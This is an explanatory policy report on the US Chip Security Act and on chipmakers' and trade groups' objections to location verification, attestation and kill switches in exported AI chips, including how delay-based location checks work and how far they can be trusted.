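# Objections to location verification and remote disabling in AI chips: security, trust, abuse and commercial interest

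## What the proposed rules would require of AI chips

An AI chip is a data-centre processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that companies use to train or run large AI models. The United States bans or requires a licence for the sale of the most capable ones to China and some other countries, but smugglers still get many of them through. Members of Congress have responded with the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require checks that exported chips have not been diverted. Some policy researchers have gone further and proposed chips that a party other than the owner could limit or switch off remotely. Chipmakers and their trade groups object that such controls weaken security, drive customers away and invite abuse by governments. The strength of these objections depends on what a rule would require a chip to do, and the bill has changed considerably on that point since May 2025.

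### Export controls and diversion

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has restricted advanced AI chips since 2022. One motive is economic and strategic. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, describes states' interest in keeping a lead in the hardware that runs modern AI. Another motive is military. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asks for confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

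American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so American investigators have few chances to intercept a shipment. The designer often does not sell directly to the final user. In an October 2026 interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University, said that a chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale is an opportunity for diversion. Diversion is the movement of a legally exported chip to a place or user that BIS did not authorize.

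Kondi used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace some of the routes by which restricted chips reach China. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts that ran through companies without credentials. Between 2023 and 2025, traders moved 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Kondi also examined Megaspeed International, an importer that brought $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. The $4.6 billion is the company's total imports, and nobody has shown how much of it was diverted. The $1.7 million and $13.4 million figures almost certainly understate the trade, since Kondi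 counted only chips named in the documents.

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equal to the computing power of one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total, and researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models from those cases. These models depend heavily on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. The true total is twice the detected number if half goes undetected, and ten times if nine tenths does. The estimate is therefore better evidence that many chips are smuggled than of the exact number. There is little dispute that smuggling occurs. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia's chief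 executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and overseas inspections. Feldgoise judges that these methods catch some smugglers but that the agency is struggling to enforce the controls on AI chips. This is why there is interest in checks on the chips themselves.

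### Location verification, attestation and remote disabling

Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where it should be. An inspector can visit the data centre and read serial numbers. In a technical method that lawmakers call ping-based, a trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, times the chip's reply to a message. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Whoever runs the check, whether the chipmaker, the exporter or BIS, learns either the chip's position or only that it is within some distance of the server. The check itself does not let anyone control the chip. If the result is bad, the consequences are legal, such as an investigation or a refused licence.

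Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity, and sometimes of the software it has loaded. The chip signs a message with a secret key stored inside it, and a verifier checks the signature. This does not show the verifier where the chip is or let the verifier control the chip. Attestation matters to location checks because a smuggler might otherwise leave a different machine at the approved address to respond in the chip's place. In the Chip Security Act, "attestation" instead means a company's statement that its chips are accounted for.

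Remote disabling lets someone other than the owner stop or limit a chip from a distance. Chipmakers call it a kill switch. Whoever holds this power can use it without learning anything about the chip or its work. In offline licensing, a design that some researchers favour, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid, expiring digital licence, so the issuer can disable it without a shut-off command by declining to renew the licence. Geofencing combines remote disabling with a location check, so the chip works only inside an approved area.

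A government could require location verification without remote disabling. The fear that Washington might shut down a customer's data centre applies only to a rule that includes disabling.

### The Chip Security Act and its versions

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the Senate companion bill, which had ten co-sponsors by February 2026 (PolicyRisk, *Chip Security Act*).

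The original text, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers chips and computers that BIS lists under certain export classification numbers, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require that every such product be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before it is exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. Anyone with an export licence would have to report promptly to BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The Secretary could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. The Secretary would have one year to study further mechanisms and would have to require any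 judged appropriate within two more years.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, loosened most of this. It extended the deadline from 180 days to one year. Chips had to be "secured by" a mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one, and on-site audits and company certifications were among the acceptable kinds, alongside ping-based verification. The draft also added that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to mandate hardware-based location verification. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same month, recommended that the Commerce Department, other federal bodies and industry explore using new and existing location verification features to keep advanced AI chips out of countries of concern. This recommendation fell well short of a requirement, but it put the administration on record as interested in the idea.

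The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. Rehman (2026), a critic who wants faster deadlines, quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The chip now needed a mechanism to reliably verify whether it had been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern", a narrower requirement than verifying its location. Huizenga then redrafted the Act as an amendment, dated 28 June, to the House's annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

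| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Location verification, with audits and company certifications among the accepted means | A mechanism for checking whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern | The same, so far as it fits the Commerce Department's own recommendations |
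| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information of diversion or tampering | The same duty | The final rule must require a report when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion | The final rule may require such reports |
| Further mechanisms after a study | The Secretary "shall" require those found appropriate | "Shall" | "May" | "May" |

At least one change does not favour exporters. The 2025 texts required a company to report only what it had credibly learned. The March version would have required a report to BIS whenever, after a reasonable time for repairs, a check could not rule out that a chip had reached someone barred from having it. This would have covered a chip that simply stopped responding. The June version kept this trigger but let the Secretary decide whether to require such reports.

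The June amendment gives the fullest picture of what a chipmaker might face. It reaches only products designed or marketed for data centres, and it leaves out ordinary central processors and network switches as well as all chips inside the United States. A "destination of concern" is a country under an American arms embargo or any other that the Secretary names. The Commerce Department would report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days, propose rules within 270 and finish them within a year. It could accept any of four kinds of proof:

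- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations, in the sense of statements, by an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary deems reliable, provided that the company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips;
- ping-based location verification through a landmark server, using software or firmware;
- other mechanisms that show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

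The Secretary may vary the requirements by region and by company. An American cloud provider that runs its own chips abroad might therefore comply with paperwork, while a reseller's customer in Southeast Asia might have to let its chips respond to a server. The amendment does not direct the Secretary to mandate any location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. Objections to putting new features into chips therefore apply to only some of the ways to comply. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

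The department would have two years to complete its first study of stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require any. By Rehman's count, a requirement could take up to four years, compared with three under the original bill.

The cost to chipmakers is uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which assesses the March version of the bill, estimates that it would cost the government $12 million through 2031, for the equivalent of ten extra staff at BIS. It also finds that the bill's mandates on private firms would cost less than $214 million a year, but this covers only the duty of firms without export licences to supply information on request. The estimate leaves out the cost of the mechanisms themselves because, by law, new conditions on an export licence do not count as mandates.

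### What the texts provide on remote disabling

None of these texts would require chipmakers to build in a kill switch, but the May 2025 bill could have led to such a requirement. Under the bill, the Secretary would have studied, among other subjects, "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which would include ways to slow or stop them. The bill said the Secretary "shall" require whatever was found appropriate in the study, so a Secretary who favoured remote disabling would have had to impose it.

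The July 2025 draft appears to strike that study, and the June 2026 amendment does not contain it. In May 2025, any further mechanisms were meant to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorized use, but by June 2026 the aim was only to "detect" illegal diversion. The July draft also added a clause that the June amendment keeps with small changes: "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a covered product, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause treats mechanisms that undermine a product's cybersecurity the same way, but the June version covers only those that "meaningfully" do so.

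The word "direct" means only that Congress is not ordering the Secretary to require a kill switch. The clause does not forbid the Secretary to require one, and a neighbouring clause preserves all the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export control law. It is arguable whether the optional power to require "enhanced" mechanisms could cover remote disabling. The narrower purpose suggests that it could not, but the June amendment still lets the Secretary study "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use. In August 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it opposed backdoors, kill switches and spyware. Supporters of the Act have overstated the clause in reply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but the clause contains no explicit ban.

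### Status in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is not yet law, but it has cleared committee in the House. The committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Representative Bill Huizenga's office, and the legislative record in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote instead. The vote came a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which the Bloomberg Government article says gave the bill new urgency.

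The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is now the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *Tech* (2026), a July 2026 news report republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, the act was going into the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes with leadership support, along with two other bills on chip exports to China. Beijing objected within days (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but the two chambers still had to agree on a common text.

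On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, calls the endorsement significant. Faisal, who draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting, writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defence bill, that Scott's was the last approval needed, and that the bill's text could appear within days. The final wording will determine whether reporting to BIS is mandatory and whether the clause on kill switches remains.

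## The chipmakers' case against built-in controls

Nvidia has argued publicly against kill switches and backdoors. Trade groups representing Nvidia and other technology firms have argued mainly against location verification, which is much closer to what the Chip Security Act would require. Nvidia, AMD and Intel themselves neither openly opposed nor endorsed the original bill, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a critical analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS attributes their caution more to fear of how foreign markets would react than to the cost of the technology.

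### Nvidia's argument against kill switches

David Reber, Nvidia's security chief, set out the company's position in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He was responding both to policymakers and commentators who want controls that can disable GPUs remotely "without user knowledge and consent" and to people who suspect that Nvidia's chips already contain such controls. According to CSIS, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market.

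Reber begins by listing uses of Nvidia's GPUs, including hospital scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and supercomputers. The implication is that anyone who could switch off the chips could switch off equipment that lives depend on. Most of these products would fall outside the June 2026 version of the Act, which covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, but Reber is arguing against kill switches in general.

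Reber's central technical claim is that a hard-coded control is a single point of failure. Every chip of a given design would contain the same control, so an attacker who learned to operate it could use it on many of them. Reber calls this "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He contrasts it with defence in depth, which layers several safeguards so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. A kill switch has to work whatever other safeguards the owner has installed, so it defeats the purpose of layering them.

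Reber also writes that established law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities and not to create them, though he does not name the law. His example is Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that could let a program read data it should not see. Governments and industry worked together to remove that risk, and a government that ordered a kill switch would be requesting the kind of weakness it once helped to eliminate. He cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access in which researchers found serious flaws.

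The last part of the argument is about consent. Some advocates of a GPU kill switch compare it to the smartphone features that let owners locate or erase their phones remotely. Reber replies that these are optional software features under the user's control. Nvidia supports software of that kind for diagnostics, performance monitoring and patching, with the customer's knowledge and consent. (It has since said it will require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to run its anti-smuggling software, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.) A hardware control is permanent, and the owner cannot remove it. Reber compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the buyer should not be driving.

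Reber writes that there is no such thing as a good "secret backdoor", but a kill switch required by a published law would not be secret. The objections about consent and single points of failure would still apply, because buyers could not refuse the switch and an attacker could try to steal the keys.

Reber never discusses location verification. He mentions "find my phone" only as a poor model for a kill switch, and his post doesn't explain why a chip should not answer a timed message from a landmark server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that neither the Act nor delay-based verification requires a kill switch or a backdoor. Transformer's publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, where one of the proponents cited in the article works. On Transformer's reading, Nvidia treats location verification, kill switches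 and backdoors as one problem because it could lose overseas customers' trust over any of them.

### The trade groups' argument against location mandates

Seven trade associations wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 21 July 2025, asking them to consider alternatives to the Act. The signatories included TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). Nvidia is a member of the SIA, whose vice president said in Senate testimony that it represents 99% of the American chip industry by revenue (Isaacs, 2025).

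The associations, which did not mention kill switches, mainly objected that Congress would be writing an untested technology into law. Location checks might work in a controlled demonstration, but nobody had shown that they would work across tens of millions of chips and servers, or against an opponent trying to defeat them. Many data centres have only an intermittent internet connection or, for security, none at all, so a landmark server cannot always reach their chips to time a reply. A Chinese company could also use chips abroad, either over the internet or by sending staff with the data, without the chips leaving their approved site. The associations added that hurried security features could slow the chips down and introduce vulnerabilities.

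The associations asked Congress to fund export enforcement first. They also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to lead a "comprehensive technical feasibility and ...", as quoted by Transformer. Much of their letter is therefore an objection to the order of events, which a successful large-scale trial would answer. They did not discuss audits or company certifications, which need no connection to the chip. A redraft dated six days before the letter had already allowed both.

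The SIA opposed the Act again in March 2026, the month the committee approved it. In a statement reproduced in DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*, SIA chief executive John Neuffer said the association could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also warned that rushing to legislate costly and unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips, and with it the effort to export the American "AI technology stack", meaning the chips, software and services that make up an AI system. Neuffer offered to work with Congress on other approaches but did not repeat the request for a NIST review.

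Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members sell chips, cloud services and AI models, developed the point about trust in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He wrote it the week before the committee was due to consider the bill. Flynn accepts that companies can have "valid commercial reasons" to verify the location of chips, and he considers the worries that allies already express about American technology unfounded. But he opposes a government mandate because it would give the impression that Washington was tightening its control over American AI products. Some countries are looking to replace American software with open-source alternatives, and others have banned certain American programs from government use. Flynn argues that if the Act passed, Chinese firms would advertise their own chips as "tracking-free".

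Flynn also objects that the latest version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification", which he describes as companies reporting to the government on the tasks customers run on American chips. That would be far more intrusive than a location check, because a customer willing to let Washington know that its chips are in Malaysia might still object strongly to revealing what they are computing.

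### Critics outside the chip companies

Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes a more detailed security argument against the original 2025 bill. American and allied organizations buy the same chips as everyone else, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where chips are used in sensitive government, military and business systems, or use the mechanism to break in and disable them. Chips stay in service for years, so the flaw could remain in older models after it was fixed in newer ones.

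O'Grady also thinks tracking chips could lead to disabling them. The Senate bill directed the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, and he cites recent proposals as evidence that policymakers might act on the results. In January 2024, the research organization RAND described offline licensing and a second design, the "fixed set", which restricts which other chips a chip can communicate with. The Center for a New American Security proposed similar mechanisms that month. O'Grady concludes that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch. The bill originally required only the study, and the June 2026 version omits it.

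O'Grady's employer, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, has ties to the industry. It falls under 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business associations, and it hosts the Cybersecurity Coalition, which signed the July 2025 letter. The coalition's founding members included Intel, which designs AI chips, as well as Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle, according to the Coalition for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Leading Cybersecurity Technology Providers Launch Coalition To Address Critical Policy Issues* (2016). His essay is therefore not independent support for the trade groups' position, although the Center has long opposed encryption backdoors, including in Britain.

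Two weeks after the bill was introduced, Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, that location tracking would not work at scale. A GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would not show which. Smugglers could send pings through proxy networks or disable them. Law-abiding firms would pay for the system and report false positives, a result Hoefer calls "regulatory theater". He prefers closer vetting of customers, tighter oversight of resellers and more diplomacy with the countries chips pass through.

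Joseph Hoefer advises clients on AI regulation at Monument Advocacy, a Washington lobbying firm, according to Tech Policy Press' *Joseph Hoefer*. Lobbying records collected by ProPublica list him as one of the firm's lobbyists on cross-border data flows for the Enterprise Cloud Coalition in early 2024. Monument Advocacy (2025) disclosed, in a filing that does not name Hoefer, that it earned $120,000 in the first quarter of 2025 from EdgeConneX, a data-centre company, for work on the place of American data-centre providers in global projects. Neither engagement concerned chip tracking, and there is no evidence that a client paid for the essay. However, the rules he criticizes could apply to clients like these.

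Most of these critics combine several objections. The objections fall into four arguments, which rest on different premises and apply to different features of a chip.

### The vulnerability argument

1. A built-in control gives someone other than the owner a way to reach the chip.
2. An attacker who finds a flaw in the control, or steals its keys, can use it too.
3. Since the same control would sit in a great many chips for years, an attacker will probably succeed at some point.
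4. The resulting damage would exceed whatever the control adds to national security.

The government should therefore not require the control. This is Reber's main argument, and it is strongest against remote disabling. A kill switch by definition gives an outsider power over the chip, so premise 1 is beyond dispute. The argument then depends on premise 3. To rebut that premise, a supporter of kill switches has to show that designers can guard the keys, or limit the damage if they are stolen, for as long as the chips are in use.

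For location verification, the argument depends mainly on premise 1. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) told Transformer that modern GPUs can already sign the replies that a delay-based check needs. A check that uses only the chip's existing functions may give an attacker very little that is new. The objection is more serious if the check needs new firmware and a connection that the data centre would otherwise keep closed. Critics cited by CSIS have this second case in mind when they warn that "calling home" creates openings for surveillance or sabotage. The argument is weakest against attestation by itself, since the key is already in the chip.

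### The lost-trust argument

1. Foreign customers will see a mandated control as a way for Washington to watch or interrupt their computing.
2. Enough of them will therefore buy from other suppliers.
3. The United States is better off when the world's AI runs on American technology.
4. The loss of customers would do more harm than the smuggling that the control prevents.

This argument applies to all three features, because it concerns what customers believe about a chip. Proof that a location check reveals only a rough distance would not help if foreign governments did not accept it. Flynn can therefore call allies' present worries unfounded and still treat them as a reason to reject the Act. Premise 3 is a view about the national interest that Nvidia's chief executive holds firmly. The first principle Huang (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, in *Statement of Jensen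 Huang*, is that the nation is "best served" when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Buyers who dislike a control may still accept it if the alternatives are worse. Flynn himself describes the American products as the higher-performing choice, and Transformer judged that Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, was far behind in both quality and scale. The argument therefore holds only if customers value freedom from tracking enough to accept weaker chips, or if rivals catch up. CSIS draws a parallel with the American F-35 fighter. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or scaled back purchases of the aircraft, partly because of concern about American control through its software. Rising costs and a desire for strategic autonomy also contributed, so the case does not show how much the software mattered. CSIS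 expects that, besides Chinese chip firms, European and Israeli ones could gain by presenting themselves as neutral.

### The abuse argument

1. A government that can give orders to a chipmaker can use any power that the chipmaker keeps over chips it has sold.
2. Governments tend to extend such powers beyond their first purpose, a pattern known as function creep.
3. A later government can change the legal limits on a power more easily than an owner can change the hardware.
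4. Owners who depend on the chips cannot refuse the control or remove it.

Another objection is that a control's authorized holder could misuse it, not just the outsiders the vulnerability argument is about. Better security would not prevent this, so on this view the safest course is never to build the control. The industry makes this argument less explicitly than the others. Reber comes close to it with his example of the car dealer, whose remote control is objectionable even if no thief ever gets hold of it.

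The argument applies most directly to remote disabling. A location check gives the government information but no way to stop the chip, so the argument applies to location verification only through premise 2. Congress might move from locating chips to disabling them, or officials might use location records against lawful customers for reasons unrelated to smuggling. O'Grady predicted the first of these. The study in the original bill partly supports his prediction, but the later drafts moved in the opposite direction.

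### The argument from burden without benefit

1. Determined smugglers can defeat or avoid a location check.
2. Even a correct location says little about who is using the chip.
3. Honest companies would bear the cost of the checks and of their false alarms.
4. The government would catch more smuggling if it spent the same effort on investigators, customer vetting and cooperation with other countries.

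This argument applies to location verification, and to attestation where a location check relies on it. It does not count against remote disabling and could even support it, because under offline licensing a smuggler who evaded every location check would still have a nearly useless chip. None of the critics would welcome this conclusion, but it is consistent with premises 1 and 2.

O'Grady expects built-in controls to require extra components, use more power and slow processing, which would add up across a large data centre. CSIS notes that major design changes usually take two to three years, while the original bill allowed six months, and that firms would also have to pay for audits and staff time. Yet the direct costs that CSIS gives are small compared with the more than $500 million it costs to design a single leading AI chip. A firmware update would cost less than $1 million, and a worldwide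 network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The server figures match an estimate from IAPS that Transformer reports. If the figures are roughly right and no new hardware is necessary, expense alone is not a sufficient objection, and the chipmakers' case rests almost entirely on premise 1, that the checks would catch few smugglers.

False alarms could be the larger burden. CSIS points out that the biggest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip's failure to respond is weak evidence that anyone has moved it. The March 2026 version of the Act would have made this a practical problem by requiring reports on chips that stopped responding.

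Critics who argue both that location checks wouldn't work and that they would create vulnerabilities have to reconcile the two claims. Hoefer writes that smugglers could easily reroute or disable location pings, and also that the pings could broadcast the whereabouts of sensitive sites. O'Grady warns that location data could be stolen but doubts that delay-based methods can locate a chip precisely. Both fears can be reasonable if they concern different designs. A GPS beacon in every server might expose exact positions, while a delay-based check gives only an upper limit on distance. An attacker gains less by stealing the less precise result.

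## How location verification works and how well it would catch smuggling

The burden that location checks place on honest exporters is hard to justify if the checks would find few diverted chips. Most proponents favour the delay-based, or ping-based, method, which engineers developed for other purposes before anyone applied it to AI chips. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes two systems in which trusted computers time messages to confirm that a user's machine, or the server behind a website, is inside a given region. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) adapted the idea to export controls.

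### The timed challenge

A check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with the secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server records how long the reply took and confirms that the signature came from that particular chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

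Because the number is new each time, a smuggler cannot prepare the answer in advance. A decoy computer in Singapore, standing in for a chip in China, would not hold the key. It would have to forward the number to China and wait for the signature, which would lengthen the reply time. As long as the key stays inside the chip, the proxy networks that Hoefer mentions could not make a distant chip look close, because a proxy can only add delay.

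The distance follows from the speed of the signal:

*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) ÷ 2

Here *d* is the distance from the server to the chip, *v* is the signal's speed, *t* is the round-trip time and *p* is the time the chip spends processing the challenge. The result is divided by two because the signal travels out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip travel time corresponds to at most 100 km between server and chip.

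Suppose a server in Singapore messages a chip and receives a valid reply 3 ms later. If we ignore processing time, a signal travelling at 200 km per ms covers at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is at most 300 km away. Southern China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 20 ms to reply. The operator can therefore rule out China without knowing the chip's exact location. The limit holds even if the message and the reply take different routes, since together they must cover at least twice the distance between the server and the chip.

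If the operator subtracts 1 ms of processing time from the measured delay to allow for signing, but the chip needs only 0.1 ms, the calculated distance limit is 90 km too short, and the chip could be outside the circle that is supposed to contain it. Subtracting nothing is always safe, because it can only make the circle too large.

Radio signals travel at nearly the vacuum speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, which is faster than light travels in fibre. IAPS points out that an operator who uses this higher speed gets a distance limit that no adversary can physically beat. The 3 ms reply would then place the chip within 450 km of Singapore, still far from China.

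The check is harder to pass when the place to be ruled out is closer. The distances in the last three rows below come from IAPS.

| Landmark server | Place to rule out | Approximate distance | Longest useful round trip, fibre speed | Longest useful round trip, vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Southern China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
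| Singapore | Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

A check that easily distinguishes Singapore from China may therefore fail to distinguish Singapore from Malaysia. This matters if a licence names a particular country or data centre, but little if the purpose is to keep chips out of China.

### Why a slow reply proves little

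A reply that takes 30 ms may come from a chip 3,000 km away or from one in the next building on a congested network. Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to a server in New York that passed through Stockholm twice and travelled 11,050 km, though the two cities are about 7,500 km apart. In the same paper, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which are roughly nine times as far apart. At 100 km per millisecond, a 356 ms reply could come from up to 35,600 km away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that reply doesn't rule out any location.

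According to IAPS, confirming that a chip is outside a restricted country is easier than working out where in the world it is, which is difficult and open to manipulation. One fast exchange with a well-placed server is enough to confirm that the chip is outside the country. IAPS proposes a hard time limit for each server, and the chip passes if the reply arrives within it. A late reply means the operator cannot rule out that the chip is in a restricted country, but it does not prove smuggling.

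The simplest version of the design could wrongly fail many chips, which is a serious weakness. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS judged that if the operator assumed signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, chips close enough to pass could still reply too slowly in more than half of cases. This was a rough impression from moderate testing.

A later design document with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes ways to reduce these failures, drawing on interviews with seven professors. Each landmark server would ping the chip several times, typically 20, and keep only the fastest reply, since congestion can only slow a signal. The servers would be close to the data centres they check and connect directly to the same internet providers. They would also ping one another regularly to measure how delay relates to distance on local networks. The operator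 would flag a chip only if suspicious readings persisted over hours or days.

Estimating distance from delays measured on local networks is more precise than using the speed of light alone, but less certain. The design document proposes a curve of the greatest plausible distance for each delay, set so that about 95% of known cases fall below it and the other 5% are further away than it allows. The curve also assumes an ordinary connection, so a chip with an unusually fast one could look closer than it is. An operator therefore has to choose between a physical limit that many chips in permitted locations will fail to meet and a statistical estimate that a capable smuggler might fool. A dense network of servers makes the choice easier, because a chip near a server can meet even the physical limit.

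Published accuracy figures vary, partly because they come from different methods and numbers of servers. IAPS cites an algorithm with a median error below 10 km under excellent conditions. The design document cites a test in Europe that was accurate to within about 100 km with 80 servers, and similar results in the United States with 450. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives a precision of about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate of about 20 miles at best. These levels of accuracy are all enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not to reliably distinguish two data centres in the same city.

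### What the operator learns

A successful check shows the operator which chip replied, when, and the farthest it could have been from the server. That distance is the radius of a circle around the server, and replies to several servers narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles overlap. If there is also a register of chips, as IAPS and others recommend, the operator can look up the chip's owner and approved site.

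The operator does not learn the chip's street address, what data it is processing or which AI model it is running. The chip signs a random number, and its message doesn't need to include anything about its work. IAPS says the mechanism would let owners make verifiable claims about the rough location of their chips without allowing invasive monitoring.

The operator would see a little more than distance, however. In the design document, the first landmark server passes the chip's network address to the others so that they can contact it too. A log of replies would also show when the machine was online. These facts reveal much less than a customer's workloads would, but a cautious customer might still care about them. (Whether the software that answers the pings gives attackers a new way in is a separate question.)

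Most GPUs cannot manage an internet connection themselves, so in the design document, an ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages. This processor must not be able to copy the GPU's key or sign on its behalf. The design needs no new hardware, but it does require some cooperation from the customer, because the data centre's owner must let the traffic through a firewall that normally blocks pings from outside.

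### Why proponents do not rely on GPS

Location verification uses delay measurements, which are accurate to tens of kilometres, even though GPS can locate a phone to within a few metres. This is because a GPS receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and then reports it, so an operator has to trust both the signals and the report. IAPS notes that ordinary GPS signals are unencrypted and easy to imitate. One research team built a working spoofing device for about $200. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change.

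Data centres are also a poor place to receive satellite signals because they are full of metal and electrical interference, and each chip or server would need an antenna. IAPS considers spoofing-resistant receivers unlikely to fit on advanced chips, and encrypted satellite positioning is mostly reserved for military use. The design document is more positive about authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites, but only as an extra check for data centres near a restricted border.

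A chip could instead report nearby mobile phone masts, Wi-Fi networks or its internet address. These methods are often more precise than timing, but they depend on infrastructure that people have long manipulated. IAPS thinks these methods and GPS could be adequate for companies that fear being caught cheating, but it would not rely on them against a smuggler with a strong reason to lie.

### The prototype and its cost

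The trade associations complained in July 2025 that the technology was untested. That is less true now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that developers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100, an earlier generation of AI chip than Nvidia now sells.

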